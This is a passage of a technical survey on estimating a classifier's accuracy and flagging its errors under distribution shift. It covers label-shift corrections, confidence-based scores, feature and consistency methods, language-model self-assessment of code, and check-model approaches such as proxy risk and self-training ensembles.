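In the two-input example, this is (0.7 − 0.111) / (0.818 − 0.111) = 0.833, as before. With more than two categories, let C be the matrix whose entry in row i, column j is the share of source inputs with prediction i and true label j, and let μ list the shares of each prediction on the target. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) gives the label weights as w = C⁻¹μ. The classifier may be inaccurate, biased or uncalibrated, as long as C is invertible. Moreo traces the same correction, under the name "adjusted classify and count", to a 2008 paper on estimating class frequencies.

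*Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) warns that inverting C can amplify small errors in C. In the two-class formula, this happens because of the division by TPR − FPR. For a classifier that catches 70% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy patients, an error of one percentage point in the share flagged changes the estimated prevalence by 1.5 points. With rates of 55% and 45%, the same error changes the estimate by 10 points. If the rates are equal, the share flagged is the same at every prevalence, so it can't be used to estimate q.

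A maximum-likelihood method uses more of the classifier's output than the matrix method does. It chooses the label weights w that make the target inputs most probable, by maximising the average of log Σ_y w_y · p_S(y | x) over those inputs. Unlike the matrix method, it depends on good source calibration, because it uses the classifier's softmax values in place of the true p_S(y | x).

Label shift can also hold within groups when it fails overall. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) allows the groups' sizes and their prevalences to change separately, provided that the inputs for each label within a group stay the same. With π_a for the target prevalence in group a, the error is

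err_T(f) = Σ_a p_T(a) · [ π_a (1 − TPR_a) + (1 − π_a) FPR_a ].

A hospital could apply this to each patient age group if it had enough labelled source films from that group to estimate the two rates, and enough unlabelled target films to estimate its prevalence.

### Does the total need weaker assumptions?

In their proof, Garg and colleagues choose a classifier whose accuracy depends on which of two candidate labelings is correct. The hospital has only one classifier, and its accuracy may be the same under both labelings.

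Suppose a hospital's films come from two scanners in equal numbers, and its assumptions allow two possible labelings. Under one, the classifier misreads every film from the first scanner and none from the second. Under the other, it does the reverse. The error rate is 50% in both cases, so the hospital knows the error rate but can't tell whether any given film was read correctly. With ten equally busy scanners and ten possible labelings, each making the classifier wrong on all the films from a different scanner and no others, the error rate is certain to be 10%, but the hospital still can't be sure that any given film was read correctly.

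Let e(x) be the probability that the classifier is wrong on input x. An assumption determines the classifier's overall error if every labelling it allows gives the same average of e(x) over the target inputs. Pointwise prediction requires the assumption to fix e(x) at every input. The first requirement is weaker, but unlabelled data alone don't meet it. Without any assumption, the true labels could agree with the classifier on all, some or none of the inputs, so its error could be anything from 0 to 100%.

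Covariate shift and label shift sometimes also give the same overall error. If the first hospital's probability of pneumonia at A is 0.8 instead of 0.9 and the rest of the two-input example is unchanged, the overall error is 20% under both assumptions. Under covariate shift, the chance of error is 20% on every film, while under label shift it is 5% at A and 56% at B. A hospital that can't choose between the assumptions can still report an error of 20%, but it can't tell a radiologist whether to reread the B films first.

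This contradicts the appendix of Garg and colleagues, who use an example with two bell-shaped input distributions to argue that the assumptions give different errors for every classifier. The last step of their derivation has a sign error. With the correct sign, the two terms in the difference between the errors can cancel, as they do for the most accurate classifier when the two labels are equally common in the source. The impossibility result still holds because it needs only one classifier for which the errors differ.

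The total loses its advantage if an estimator has to work for every classifier. Take a two-class problem and a group of inputs G on which f has accuracy a_G, and let f′ be the classifier that reverses f's predictions on G and copies them elsewhere. Then

acc(f) − acc(f′) = p_T(G) · (2a_G − 1).

Two correct totals therefore give the accuracy on G, and G can be as small as one likes.

Some learning algorithms are allowed to reject a whole test set, and others to reject single inputs. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that any computationally efficient algorithm of the first kind can be turned into an efficient one of the second, if both must work for all input distributions. When the original algorithm rejects a test set, it has detected a difference from the training inputs. That difference gives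 a rule for guessing whether a single input came from the training set or the test set, at first only slightly better than chance. The new algorithm combines many such rules to divide the inputs into regions, then rejects the regions that contain almost only test inputs.

So judging aggregate accuracy is not computationally easier in that setting than judging individual predictions. But the setting is narrow, because one fixed function determines every label without noise, and the algorithm trains its own classifier instead of judging a given one. The algorithm also rejects unfamiliar inputs, even though the classifier may be right on many of them.

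### Noise in the labels

When labels are noisy, a pointwise method can at best estimate the probability that the classifier is right on an input, and that is also hard. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, examines a much easier situation than the second hospital's, with plenty of labelled data and no shift.

Barber's result applies to any yes-or-no outcome, including whether the classifier is right on a film. Suppose a method gives each new film an interval that contains its true probability of a correct prediction 90% of the time, whatever the distribution of the data. Barber proves that, if no two films are identical, the interval must also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, at least 90% of the time. The interval has to allow for two possibilities because the data would look the same under either: every film has an 80% chance of a correct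 prediction, or the classifier is certain to be right on 80% of films and certain to be wrong on the rest.

If the classifier has a 0.8 probability of being correct on every input, Barber's formula gives an average interval length of at least 0.75 for that probability, regardless of the number of labels. A 90% interval for overall accuracy is about 4 points wide with 1,000 labels and 0.4 points wide with 100,000. Without any assumption about the distribution, overall accuracy is much easier to estimate in this example than the probability of being correct on a particular input.

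Pointwise methods avoid this limit by assuming that similar films have similar chances of error, or by offering a weaker guarantee. Calibration, for example, concerns the average over all films with the same score, which we can confirm with a large enough group of films.

*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) considers methods that return a set of classes for each input. For every class, the set must include that class with a chosen probability when it is the true one. Two target distributions can have the same input distribution but differ in which inputs belong to a rare class. To keep its guarantee under one of them, a method without target labels must add that class to many sets where it doesn't belong under the other. This limit comes from the shift and remains even if the input distribution is fully known, whereas Barber's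 comes from seeing each input only once.

### Methods under the wrong shift

Moreo's experiments show how much the choice of assumption matters in practice. They cover calibration, accuracy prediction and quantification (estimating how common each class is), all on two-class problems.

For covariate shift, Moreo trained sentiment classifiers on one of three review collections (IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp) and built test batches of 250 reviews in which a second collection gradually replaced the first. For label shift, Moreo took test batches from ten tabular datasets, with the share of positives drawn at random between 0 and 100%.

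| Task | Best under covariate shift | Best under label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | methods adapted from accuracy prediction and quantification | maximum likelihood, after recalibration on the source |
| Quantification | TransCal, which recalibrates using input weights | KDEy, which matches the distribution of scores |
| Accuracy prediction | difference of confidences | LEAP, which solves equations based on label shift |

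The methods that did best under covariate shift were often among the worst under label shift, and vice versa. For quantification, TransCal had the best average rank under covariate shift and the worst of 13 methods under label shift. LEAP predicted accuracy best under label shift, but under covariate shift it did no better than reusing the old accuracy figure.

Errors could be much larger in single cases. For one classifier trained on Yelp and tested on Rotten Tomatoes, reusing the source accuracy gave an average error of 11.3 points. Moreo also built accuracy estimates from two quantification methods. The first averages the predicted probabilities, which suits covariate shift, and it reduced the error to 2.4 points. The second applies a correction based on true and false positive rates, which suits label shift, and it raised the error to 25.4 points.

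Making the right assumption about the shift wasn't always enough either. On one dataset with simulated label shift, LEAP's estimates of a naive Bayes classifier's accuracy were off by 32.5 points on average, compared with 27.3 for simply reusing its accuracy from before the shift. Counting the classifier's predictions gave class frequencies about as wrong as a constant guess would, so it probably put nearly every input in the same class. Its true and false positive rates would then be almost equal, and label-shift corrections break down when that happens.

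The difference of confidences, which adjusts the source accuracy by the change in average confidence, predicted accuracy well under both label shift and covariate shift. It had an advantage under label shift because Moreo fitted it to batches drawn by the same procedure as the test batches. Under covariate shift it ranked first without that advantage, though not significantly ahead of average thresholded confidence.

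Moreo concludes that users need to know which kind of shift they face and calls for better ways of detecting it. In the two-input example, however, no method can distinguish the two cases from the unlabelled films alone, because the films are identical in both. Distinguishing them requires other evidence, such as knowledge of what causes what or a record of how the data were produced.

### Changes in the population and faults in the data

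Leest and colleagues use such records. Their main example is a music streaming service whose classifier predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening activity drops, people may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or a failed database join may have replaced their activity counts with zeros, in which case they are as likely to stay as before. The recorded inputs can look the same in both cases.

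Importance weighting treats the drop as a change in the population and gives more weight to inactive subscribers in the labelled data. Optimal transport, another estimation method, matches each new record to a labelled one and carries the label over, which suits a change in recording. Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and measured how far each method's estimate was from the classifier's true F1, in points:

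| What changed | Assuming no loss | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers became less active | 12 | 1 | 41 |
| The join failed | 9 | 16 | 5 |
| Both | 6 | 11 | 36 |

Each method did well on the change it assumes. With both changes present, assuming no loss was the best of the three.

The paper's own method reproduces the two changes, the data fault and the shift in population, separately on the labelled data. If system logs show that the join failed for half of the new records, the method applies the same fault to half of the old ones. It then weights the old records to match the new population, using only features that the fault didn't affect. Finally, it runs the classifier on the altered records and scores the predictions against their existing labels.

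On twelve public tabular datasets with simulated missing values, this method's accuracy estimates were off by 1.70 points on average, compared with 2.55 for importance weighting and 3.38 for reusing the old accuracy figure. On the streaming data, the errors were 2.95, 4.87 and 13.45 points, respectively. In most of these experiments, the researchers specified for the method which faults they had introduced. When they introduced four faults at once and left some unspecified, the estimates became less accurate with each unspecified fault.

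Leest and colleagues also followed one streaming classifier for twelve weeks. Its performance fell sharply in the eighth week, and the method missed the fall. This fall was in the data before the researchers added any faults. The share of subscribers who left had nearly doubled from the week before, for reasons the researchers could not establish, and the labels that revealed this arrived only after 37 days.

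## Scoring single predictions from the classifier's own outputs

The simplest pointwise methods compute a score s(x) from the classifier's output for a single input x and flag the prediction as wrong if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold t. Importance weighting and the label-shift corrections instead start from an assumption about the shift.

### Five scores and a threshold

Suppose a classifier labels chest X-rays as pneumonia, another disease or healthy, and its logits for one X-ray are 3, 1 and 0. The softmax values p_k are then 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042.

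| Score | Definition | Value for this film | Sign of a correct prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | largest p_k | 0.844 | high |
| Entropy | −Σ p_k log p_k | 0.52 | low |
| Margin | largest logit minus second largest | 2 | high |
| Energy score | log Σ exp(z_k) | 3.17 | high |
| Trust score | distance to the nearest other category ÷ distance to the predicted one | depends on the training films | high |

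The maximum softmax probability is the confidence c(x) from earlier. Cattelan and Silva (2023) point out in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* that it would be the best possible score for 0-1 error if the softmax values were the true label probabilities. Entropy also depends on how the remaining probability is spread, while the margin compares only the top two categories.

Adding 10 to all three logits raises the energy score to 13.17 but leaves the first three scores unchanged. The classifier still gives pneumonia the same probability, so the increase in the energy score is little help in judging whether the prediction is right.

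The trust score uses the network's features, the numbers that its second-to-last layer computes for each film. If a film's features lie 3 units from the nearest training films of the predicted category and 6 units from the nearest of any other category, the score is 6/3 = 2. A score below 1 means that the film lies closer to another category than to the predicted one.

In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) compared several of these scores on four image networks and four datasets, without distribution shift. The average AUROC for separating right from wrong predictions was 0.876 for confidence, 0.874 for the margin, 0.870 for entropy and 0.784 for energy.

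Developers usually choose the threshold using labelled source data. A stricter threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct predictions. For one accurate ImageNet network, Cattelan and Silva found that a threshold accepting 61.9% of predictions gave an error rate of 2% among the accepted predictions.

### Temperature scaling and the order of the scores

With two categories, confidence depends only on the gap g between the two logits:

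c(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g/τ)).

At any temperature τ, a larger gap gives a higher confidence. In the earlier example, raising τ from 1 to 2 lowered the confidence of a film with a gap of 2 to 0.73. A film with a gap of 1 drops to 0.62, so the first film still ranks higher. Temperature scaling can therefore make a two-class classifier much better calibrated without changing its AUROC. With τ = 2, a threshold of 0.80 before scaling flags the same films as a threshold of 0.67 after it. With two classes, entropy and the margin also depend only on the gap g, so they rank the films in the same order as confidence.

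With more categories there are several gaps. If g_k is the amount by which the largest logit exceeds the logit of category k, then

c(x) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−g_k/τ)),

where the sum runs over all categories except the predicted one. At a low temperature the smallest gap dominates the sum, while at a high temperature all the gaps matter. Two inputs can therefore swap places, as in an example from *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025):

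| Image | Softmax values at τ = 1 | Confidence at τ = 0.3 | at τ = 1 | at τ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Image A has a close runner-up class, so image B overtakes it in confidence at the low temperature. Temperature scaling divides every logit margin by the same number, so it never changes the order of the margins.

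In practice, temperature scaling usually reorders predictions only slightly. In Kalita and Singh's comparison, it left the average AUROC at 0.876. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) found that it improved the calibration of three networks on CIFAR-100 but hardly changed the ranking of errors.

A different adjustment of the same logits sometimes helps much more. Cattelan and Silva studied 84 ImageNet classifiers, some of which were accurate but had confidence scores that separated correct from incorrect predictions poorly. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, no confidence threshold brought the error rate among accepted predictions below 5%. Cattelan and Silva subtract the average logit from each logit, divide by a measure of the logits' overall size, and use the largest result as the score. This amounts to using a separate temperature for each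 input. With the adjusted score, EfficientNet-V2-XL reached a 2% error rate while accepting 55.3% of its predictions. Tuning the adjustment requires labelled source data but no target labels, and Cattelan and Silva report that the gains persist under shift.

### What a shift does to the scores

A shift can make a confidence threshold fail without changing how predictions are ranked. Suppose that every wrong prediction at the first hospital has a logit gap of 1 and every right one a gap of 2. Their confidences are 0.73 and 0.88, so a threshold of 0.80 separates them. If images from the second hospital's scanner double every logit, the confidences become 0.88 and 0.98. The AUROC is still 1, but every wrong prediction now exceeds the 0.80 threshold.

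Real shifts tend to damage both calibration and ranking. Kalita and Singh tested 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. On images with added noise, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points. The AUROC of confidence fell from 0.920 on clean images to 0.835 across 19 kinds of corruption. Rabanser and Papernot found that as corruptions became more severe, accuracy among the most confident predictions fell further below what a perfect ranking would achieve.

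Some confident errors cannot be detected from the output. The last layer of a network computes the logits from the features, and confidence reduces the logits to one number. Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that for ViT-B/16, an image network with 768 features, small changes in the features affect confidence only along a single direction. Such changes in the other 767 directions have almost no effect on it, even if they distinguish right predictions from wrong ones.

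Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025), in *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, attribute some confident errors to spurious correlations. An X-ray classifier that relies on the hospital's metal token to predict pneumonia could be very confident that a healthy patient has pneumonia if the token shows clearly on the film.

Their own method checks an image for describable attributes, such as a camel's humps and shaggy coat, using CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Confidence is low if the best-matching attributes belong to several categories. On ImageNet, with no distribution shift, the method reached an AUROC of 0.809, compared with 0.794 for CLIP's ordinary confidence. Simply averaging the attribute matches within each category and taking the softmax gave 0.808, so nearly all of the gain came from the attribute descriptions.

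### Errors and unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection tries to identify inputs unlike the training data, and researchers often use its scores to find classification errors. But an unfamiliar input can be easy to classify. A chest X-ray from a new scanner may look unlike every training image and still show pneumonia so plainly that the classifier gets it right. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would raise a false alarm on that X-ray. It would also miss the error if the classifier overlooked early pneumonia on an ordinary X-ray from the hospital that supplied the training data.

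Detecting out-of-distribution inputs and detecting errors are the same task when an input belongs to none of the classifier's categories, because any prediction is wrong. If a pneumonia classifier receives an X-ray of a knee, both "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" are wrong. Standard tests of out-of-distribution detection often use such inputs. When Kalita and Singh mixed photographs of house numbers into CIFAR-10, energy and confidence separated the two sets almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.889 and 0.890. This doesn't mean that energy is as good as confidence at finding errors on familiar categories.

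Shin and Kim measured error detection on 77 shifted versions of ImageNet, which kept the original categories. They comprised 15 corruptions at five strengths, a set of difficult natural photographs and a set of drawings and other renditions. The table gives the average AUROC for three networks:

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
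| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Trust score | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |

None of the alternatives beat plain confidence. On ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the training data, did worse than chance.

Training can also make a classifier better at detecting unfamiliar inputs but worse at detecting its own errors. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained a CIFAR-100 network with CutMix, which pastes pieces of one training image into another. The network became slightly more accurate and better at recognising handwritten digits as unfamiliar, but its confidence became less useful for telling its errors from its correct predictions.

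### Adding features to confidence

Feature distances can still help if they add information that confidence lacks. Shin and Kim found that these distances mostly measure how clearly an image belongs to one category and not another, which confidence already reflects. Measuring distance to training images of the predicted category, instead of to all training images, raised AUROC by 5.6 points when the distance was used alone, but only by about 0.2 points when it was combined with confidence.

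Their method, CANARY, therefore removes the part of the features that overlaps most with confidence:

1. It finds the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, and subtracts them. What remains is the residual.
2. For a new image, it measures the distance from the residual to the hundredth-nearest residual among correctly classified training images of the predicted category.
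3. It converts this distance and the confidence into percentiles, s_r and s_m, by comparing them with those of correctly classified validation images.
4. It combines them as w·log s_m + (1 − w)·log s_r, with w chosen on labelled source data.

The weight on confidence, w, was between 0.70 and 0.95. CANARY's AUROC matched or exceeded that of confidence in 379 of the 385 combinations of network and shift, which covered five networks, and was never lower by more than 0.0002. The average gains were small, from 0.854 to 0.855 on ViT-B/16, 0.853 to 0.858 on ConvNeXt-B and 0.832 to 0.841 on EfficientNet-B4. The largest of these gains means that, out of 100 random pairs of a right and a wrong prediction, CANARY orders about one more pair correctly than confidence does.

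Gains were larger for networks whose confidence ranked errors poorly on clean data, so a developer can forecast the gain using only source labels. For example, of two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training, the one with the weaker confidence score gained 0.42 points of AUROC under shift, and the other gained 0.08. Gains were also larger under natural shifts than under artificial corruptions.

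CANARY doesn't always make the best use of the features. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, a detector based on distance to the decision boundary scored 0.801 on one network, against 0.796 for CANARY and 0.792 for confidence, but on ImageNet it scored up to 0.066 below confidence. CANARY also can't detect an error when a shifted image has features typical of the wrong category, because the image's residual then looks normal.

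A poorly chosen combination of scores can reduce performance. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) added an ordinary feature distance to confidence and entropy, and the AUROC on CIFAR-10 without any shift fell from 0.9235 to 0.8814. This result comes from a single training run.

### Consistency under small changes

Another way to get more information is to alter the input slightly and run the classifier again. Kalita and Singh made six mild changes to each image: a rotation of two degrees, small increases in brightness and contrast, faint noise, a light blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score averages two numbers: the share of changes that leave the predicted category the same, and one minus the average change in confidence.

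On clean data, this score did worse than confidence in every family of models. Across the four networks and four datasets from the first comparison, its AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for confidence, and it took 8 to 15 times as much computation.

A simple inequality helps explain the result. Let γ be the original margin and Δ the vector of changes in the logits. For another category to overtake the predicted one, its logit must gain at least γ on that of the predicted category. The difference between two entries of a vector is at most √2 times the vector's length, so the prediction can change only if

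γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖.

The classifier's output already contains γ, so consistency can add information only if right and wrong predictions with similar outputs tend to move by different amounts. Kalita and Singh grouped images by margin and found almost no such difference on clean data. Within the groups, the size of the movement separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.515, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

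On four kinds of noisy image, however, consistency beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11 AUROC, and a score based on the blur alone reached 0.878 against 0.753 for the margin. Blurring removes some of the noise, so if the prediction changes, the noise probably caused the original prediction. On blurred images, consistency was about 0.04 worse than the margin. A hospital could choose the blur test without labels, but only if it knew that its new scanner produced noisy images.

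Learning how to combine consistency with confidence doesn't remove this requirement. Kalita and Singh fitted the combination on different labelled data and measured how much the consistency features added on noisy images:

| Labelled data used for fitting | Gain in AUROC |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | 0.13 |
| Other corruptions, including other kinds of noise | 0.067 |
| Other corruptions, without any noise | 0.002 |
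| Clean images | 0.009 |

Averaging the classifier's confidence over altered copies of an image worked better than measuring how much the predictions for those copies disagree. With mirrored and slightly shifted copies, the average had an AUROC of 0.939 on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.920 for ordinary confidence. In a second collection of 13 models, the two scores tied at 0.865.

Consistency also helped detect adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an image to cause a confident error. It separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, while confidence scored 0.37 because the classifier was more confident on attacked images. An attacker who also optimised for consistency could evade the check, but only 6% of those attacks changed the prediction, down from 98%.

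### Two scores and two thresholds

A deployed classifier may misclassify ordinary inputs and may also receive inputs from outside its categories. Li and colleagues therefore accept a prediction only if it passes two thresholds, one on confidence and one on an out-of-distribution score. They evaluate the two thresholds together by F1, with correct, accepted predictions as the positive class, so every accepted outlier lowers the F1.

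With a CIFAR-100 network, confidence alone gave an F1 of 67.4% when the outliers were photographs similar to the training data, and 57.0% when they were very different, such as handwritten digits. Adding the best second score raised these to 67.7% and 59.2%. On ImageNet, the best gains were 0.2 and 0.6 points.

These comparisons overstate the benefit of the second score because they use the test labels to find the best pair of thresholds. Adding a score can't reduce F1 under this rule, since a low enough second threshold rejects nothing. Li and colleagues also ran a fairer test, choosing the thresholds with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers and then testing with handwritten digits as outliers. The F1 was 24.4% for confidence alone and 26.0% for the pair, a gain of 1.6 points. With the best thresholds for the digits, the figures would have been 27.2% and 31.9%, a gain of 4.7 points. For the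 pair, the best threshold on confidence was 0.93 with the photographs and 0.37 with the digits.

The familiar images in these tests came from the source distribution. The remaining gain is therefore in rejecting outliers, and it doesn't show that a second score finds more of the classifier's errors on chest X-rays from a new hospital.

### Predicting whether code is correct

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) studies language models that judge their own programs. Two open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, solved programming problems and answered "Yes" or "No" to whether each solution was correct. The researchers then tried to predict, without running the code, whether each program would pass its tests and whether the model's answer about it was right. The second task is error detection for a two-class classifier.

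They compared six predictors:

- Confidence is the probability of the model's answer.
- EigenScore measures how similar the model's internal states are across several solutions to the same problem.
- A probe is a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state to predict correctness.
- LAT finds the main direction in which the internal states for passing and failing programs differ.
- Counterfactual simulation copies a small part of the internal state for one program into the model's runs on 16 others, and checks how consistently the verdicts change to match.
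- A value probe reads that same part of the internal state directly.

The researchers trained the last four on labelled programs. They then changed either the programming language (Python, C++ or Java) or the benchmark. LiveCodeBench contains competition problems, while BigCodeBench contains practical tasks that use software libraries. The AUROCs for predicting whether the verdict was right were:

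| Model and predictor | Same language | New language | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.552 | 0.669 |
| Qwen: probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.480 | 0.516 |
| Qwen: counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.453 | 0.680 |
| Qwen: value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.695 |
| gpt-oss: confidence | 0.542 | 0.536 | 0.598 | 0.544 |
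| gpt-oss: probe | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.478 | 0.476 |
| gpt-oss: counterfactual simulation | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.572 | 0.556 |
| gpt-oss: value probe | 0.713 | 0.646 | 0.599 | 0.605 |

A substantial part of the gain over confidence remained when the language changed. The value probe still led by 0.09 for Qwen, and the trained predictors led by 0.11 to 0.16 for gpt-oss. The gains were unreliable between benchmarks. When Campos and colleagues trained the predictors on LiveCodeBench and tested them on BigCodeBench, all three for Qwen did worse than both confidence and guessing.

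For program correctness, the trained predictors lost most of their lead over confidence in a new language. For Qwen, confidence scored 0.755 and the best alternative 0.810. For gpt-oss, no trained method was significantly better than confidence. Confidence also did about as well as predictors trained on a different benchmark. For Qwen, it scored 0.650 on BigCodeBench, compared with 0.656 for the best predictor trained on LiveCodeBench. On LiveCodeBench, confidence and the best predictor trained on BigCodeBench both scored 0.815. EigenScore never significantly beat confidence at predicting which problems a model would solve.

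Many of these scores reflect the difficulty of the problem more than the quality of the program. In a new language, every method had an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.64 for both models when comparing passing and failing programs written for the same problem. Campos and colleagues also trained a probe on Qwen's internal state after it had read the problem, just before it began to write. Without a change of language, this probe predicted program correctness with an AUROC of 0.891, compared with 0.886 for a probe that used the model's state after it had read the finished program.

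## Finding errors through disagreement with other models

A classifier can be wrong even when its confidence is high and the features look normal. Another model may classify the same input differently, and when two models disagree, at least one is wrong. Check-model methods train a second model h, the check model, and flag the prediction f(x) as an error whenever h(x) ≠ f(x). They need only the classifier's predictions, so a hospital can apply them to a commercial product that doesn't output its confidence.

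### What a check model has to do

The flags are perfect if the check model agrees with the classifier wherever the classifier is right and disagrees wherever it is wrong. Chen and colleagues observe that agreement on the right predictions is usually easy to get, because both models learn from the same labelled source data. Disagreement on the wrong predictions is harder, because the check model can learn the same mistakes. With three or more categories, though, the check model doesn't have to be right about these inputs, because a different wrong answer also raises the flag.

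Suppose the classifier labels 1,000 chest X-rays as pneumonia or no pneumonia and gets 200 wrong. The check model gets 150 wrong, including 90 of the same films. With only two categories, the models agree on those 90 films, so they are missed errors. The 60 films that only the check model gets wrong are false alarms. The method flags the 170 films on which the models disagree and estimates an accuracy of 83%, when the true accuracy is 80%. As before, the gap is the number of missed errors minus the number of false alarms, divided by the number of films. Chen and colleagues express it in terms of the covariance between the two models' errors. With two categories, the estimate is exact when the classifier shares half of the check model's errors, which here would be 75 of the 150.

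### Proxy risk

Chuang and colleagues obtain their check models through domain adaptation. They split a network into an encoder, which turns an input into features, and a predictor, which turns the features into a category. Training minimises

source error + α · d(source features, target features),

where d measures how much the two distributions of features differ. In practice, another network tries to tell source features from target features, and the encoder learns to make that impossible. If the encoder removes whatever distinguishes the two hospitals' films, a predictor that works on the first hospital's features may also work on the second's.

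Many networks can reach a low value of this objective. The method searches among them for the one that disagrees most with the classifier on the target inputs. That network's disagreement rate, called the proxy risk, is the estimate of the classifier's error rate. The search starts from a trained check model and continues training it to disagree with the classifier, with a penalty if the objective rises.

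The reason for taking the maximum is a simple inequality. If the classifier is wrong on an input, either the check model disagrees with it or the check model is wrong too. The classifier's error rate is therefore at most its disagreement with any given check model plus that check model's own error rate. Nobody knows which check model is best on the target, but the maximum disagreement is at least as large as the disagreement with the best one, so

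err_T(f) ≤ proxy risk + target error of the best check model.

The maximum also tends to underestimate accuracy. Suppose the classifier misclassifies 100 of 1,000 films. One available check model is perfect and disagrees with it on those 100 films. Another is right on those 100 but misclassifies 50 others, so it disagrees on 150. The search picks the second model, so the estimated error rate is 15% instead of 10%. Chuang and colleagues prove that the estimate can't be off by more than the target error of the worst available check model, which is 5% here. Allowing more check models makes it more likely that a good one is available, but it also allows more disagreement caused by the check models' own errors.

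A critic is a model trained to agree with the classifier on source data and disagree with it on target data. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) illustrates an extreme case in which the target inputs have moved away from the source, but the classifier is right on all of them. A critic can match the classifier on the source and contradict it on the target, so every disagreement is a false alarm. Critics are still used to bound a classifier's error and to detect harmful shifts, as in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025).

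Chuang and colleagues estimated the error rates of ordinary networks with an average error of 7.3 points on digits and 3.4 points on photographs of office objects. Estimates based on the drop in average confidence were off by 40.6 and 10.6 points, respectively. On four pairs of datasets, the F1 of Chuang and colleagues' flags was between 0.908 and 0.985. Chen and colleagues later measured lower average F1 scores for the same method, 0.844 on digits and 0.605 on office objects. These F1 scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the dataset pairs differ and Chuang and colleagues don't state which class they count as positive.

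Matching the features can also cause errors in the check model. Suppose 10% of the first hospital's films show pneumonia and 30% of the second's do. If the features have identical distributions at both hospitals, the check model predicts pneumonia equally often at both. A check model that is perfect at the first hospital then calls 10% of the second hospital's films pneumonia, and is wrong on at least 20% of them. A very flexible encoder can also match the source features of one category to the target features of another. Chuang and colleagues construct an example in which such a network minimises the training objective perfectly but misclassifies every target input.

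### Self-training ensembles

Chen and colleagues replace the single check model with an ensemble, a group of N models, and use the errors it finds to train the next ensemble:

1. Train N check models on the labelled source data.
2. Classify every target input by a vote of the check models, and flag the inputs on which the vote differs from the classifier's prediction.
3. Give each flagged input the winning category as a provisional label, or pseudo-label.
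4. Train a new ensemble on the source data and the pseudo-labelled inputs, with a small weight (0.1) on the latter.
5. Replace the old flags with those of the new ensemble, and repeat for T rounds.

The last round's flags determine the verdict on each input and, as before, the accuracy estimate. A pseudo-label mainly serves to keep the new ensemble disagreeing with the classifier on that input, so it doesn't have to be correct. Correct pseudo-labels also help the ensemble learn the target data. In a test with a classifier trained on plain handwritten digits and used on digits with coloured backgrounds, about 94% of the pseudo-labels were correct, and the ensemble's accuracy rose from 89.6% to 94.5% over three rounds.

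The paper tests two ways of building the ensemble. The random-initialization version (RI) trains N networks from different random starting weights, then fine-tunes each one briefly in every round. Such networks tend to give different answers on unfamiliar inputs, and RI relies on this. The representation-matching version (RM) starts from one domain-adapted network of the kind behind proxy risk, trains it for N more epochs (passes through the data) while still matching source and target features, and saves a copy after each epoch to form the ensemble. RM is meant to make the check models right on the target, while RI only needs them to differ. Unlike proxy risk, neither version rewards disagreement on all target inputs.

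The next table shows RM's accuracy estimates (in %) before and after self-training. MNIST, MNIST-M and USPS contain images of digits. The other three contain images of office objects, which are shop pictures (Amazon), high-quality photographs (DSLR) and webcam images.

| Source → target | True accuracy | First ensemble's estimate | Estimate after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 27.2 | 33.1 | 27.5 |
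| MNIST → USPS | 67.6 | 70.3 | 68.2 |
| MNIST-M → USPS | 60.0 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| Amazon → DSLR | 76.3 | 80.5 | 78.1 |
| DSLR → Webcam | 96.0 | 95.9 | 95.1 |
| Amazon → Webcam | 73.0 | 74.3 | 70.6 |

The first ensemble overestimated accuracy in five of the six cases, as expected if it repeats some of the classifier's mistakes. Self-training improved four estimates but made the other two slightly worse by flagging too many inputs.

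### The three conditions and the theorem

The theorem covers a version of the method that flags an input when less than a share τ of the ensemble agrees with the classifier. It requires three conditions in every round:

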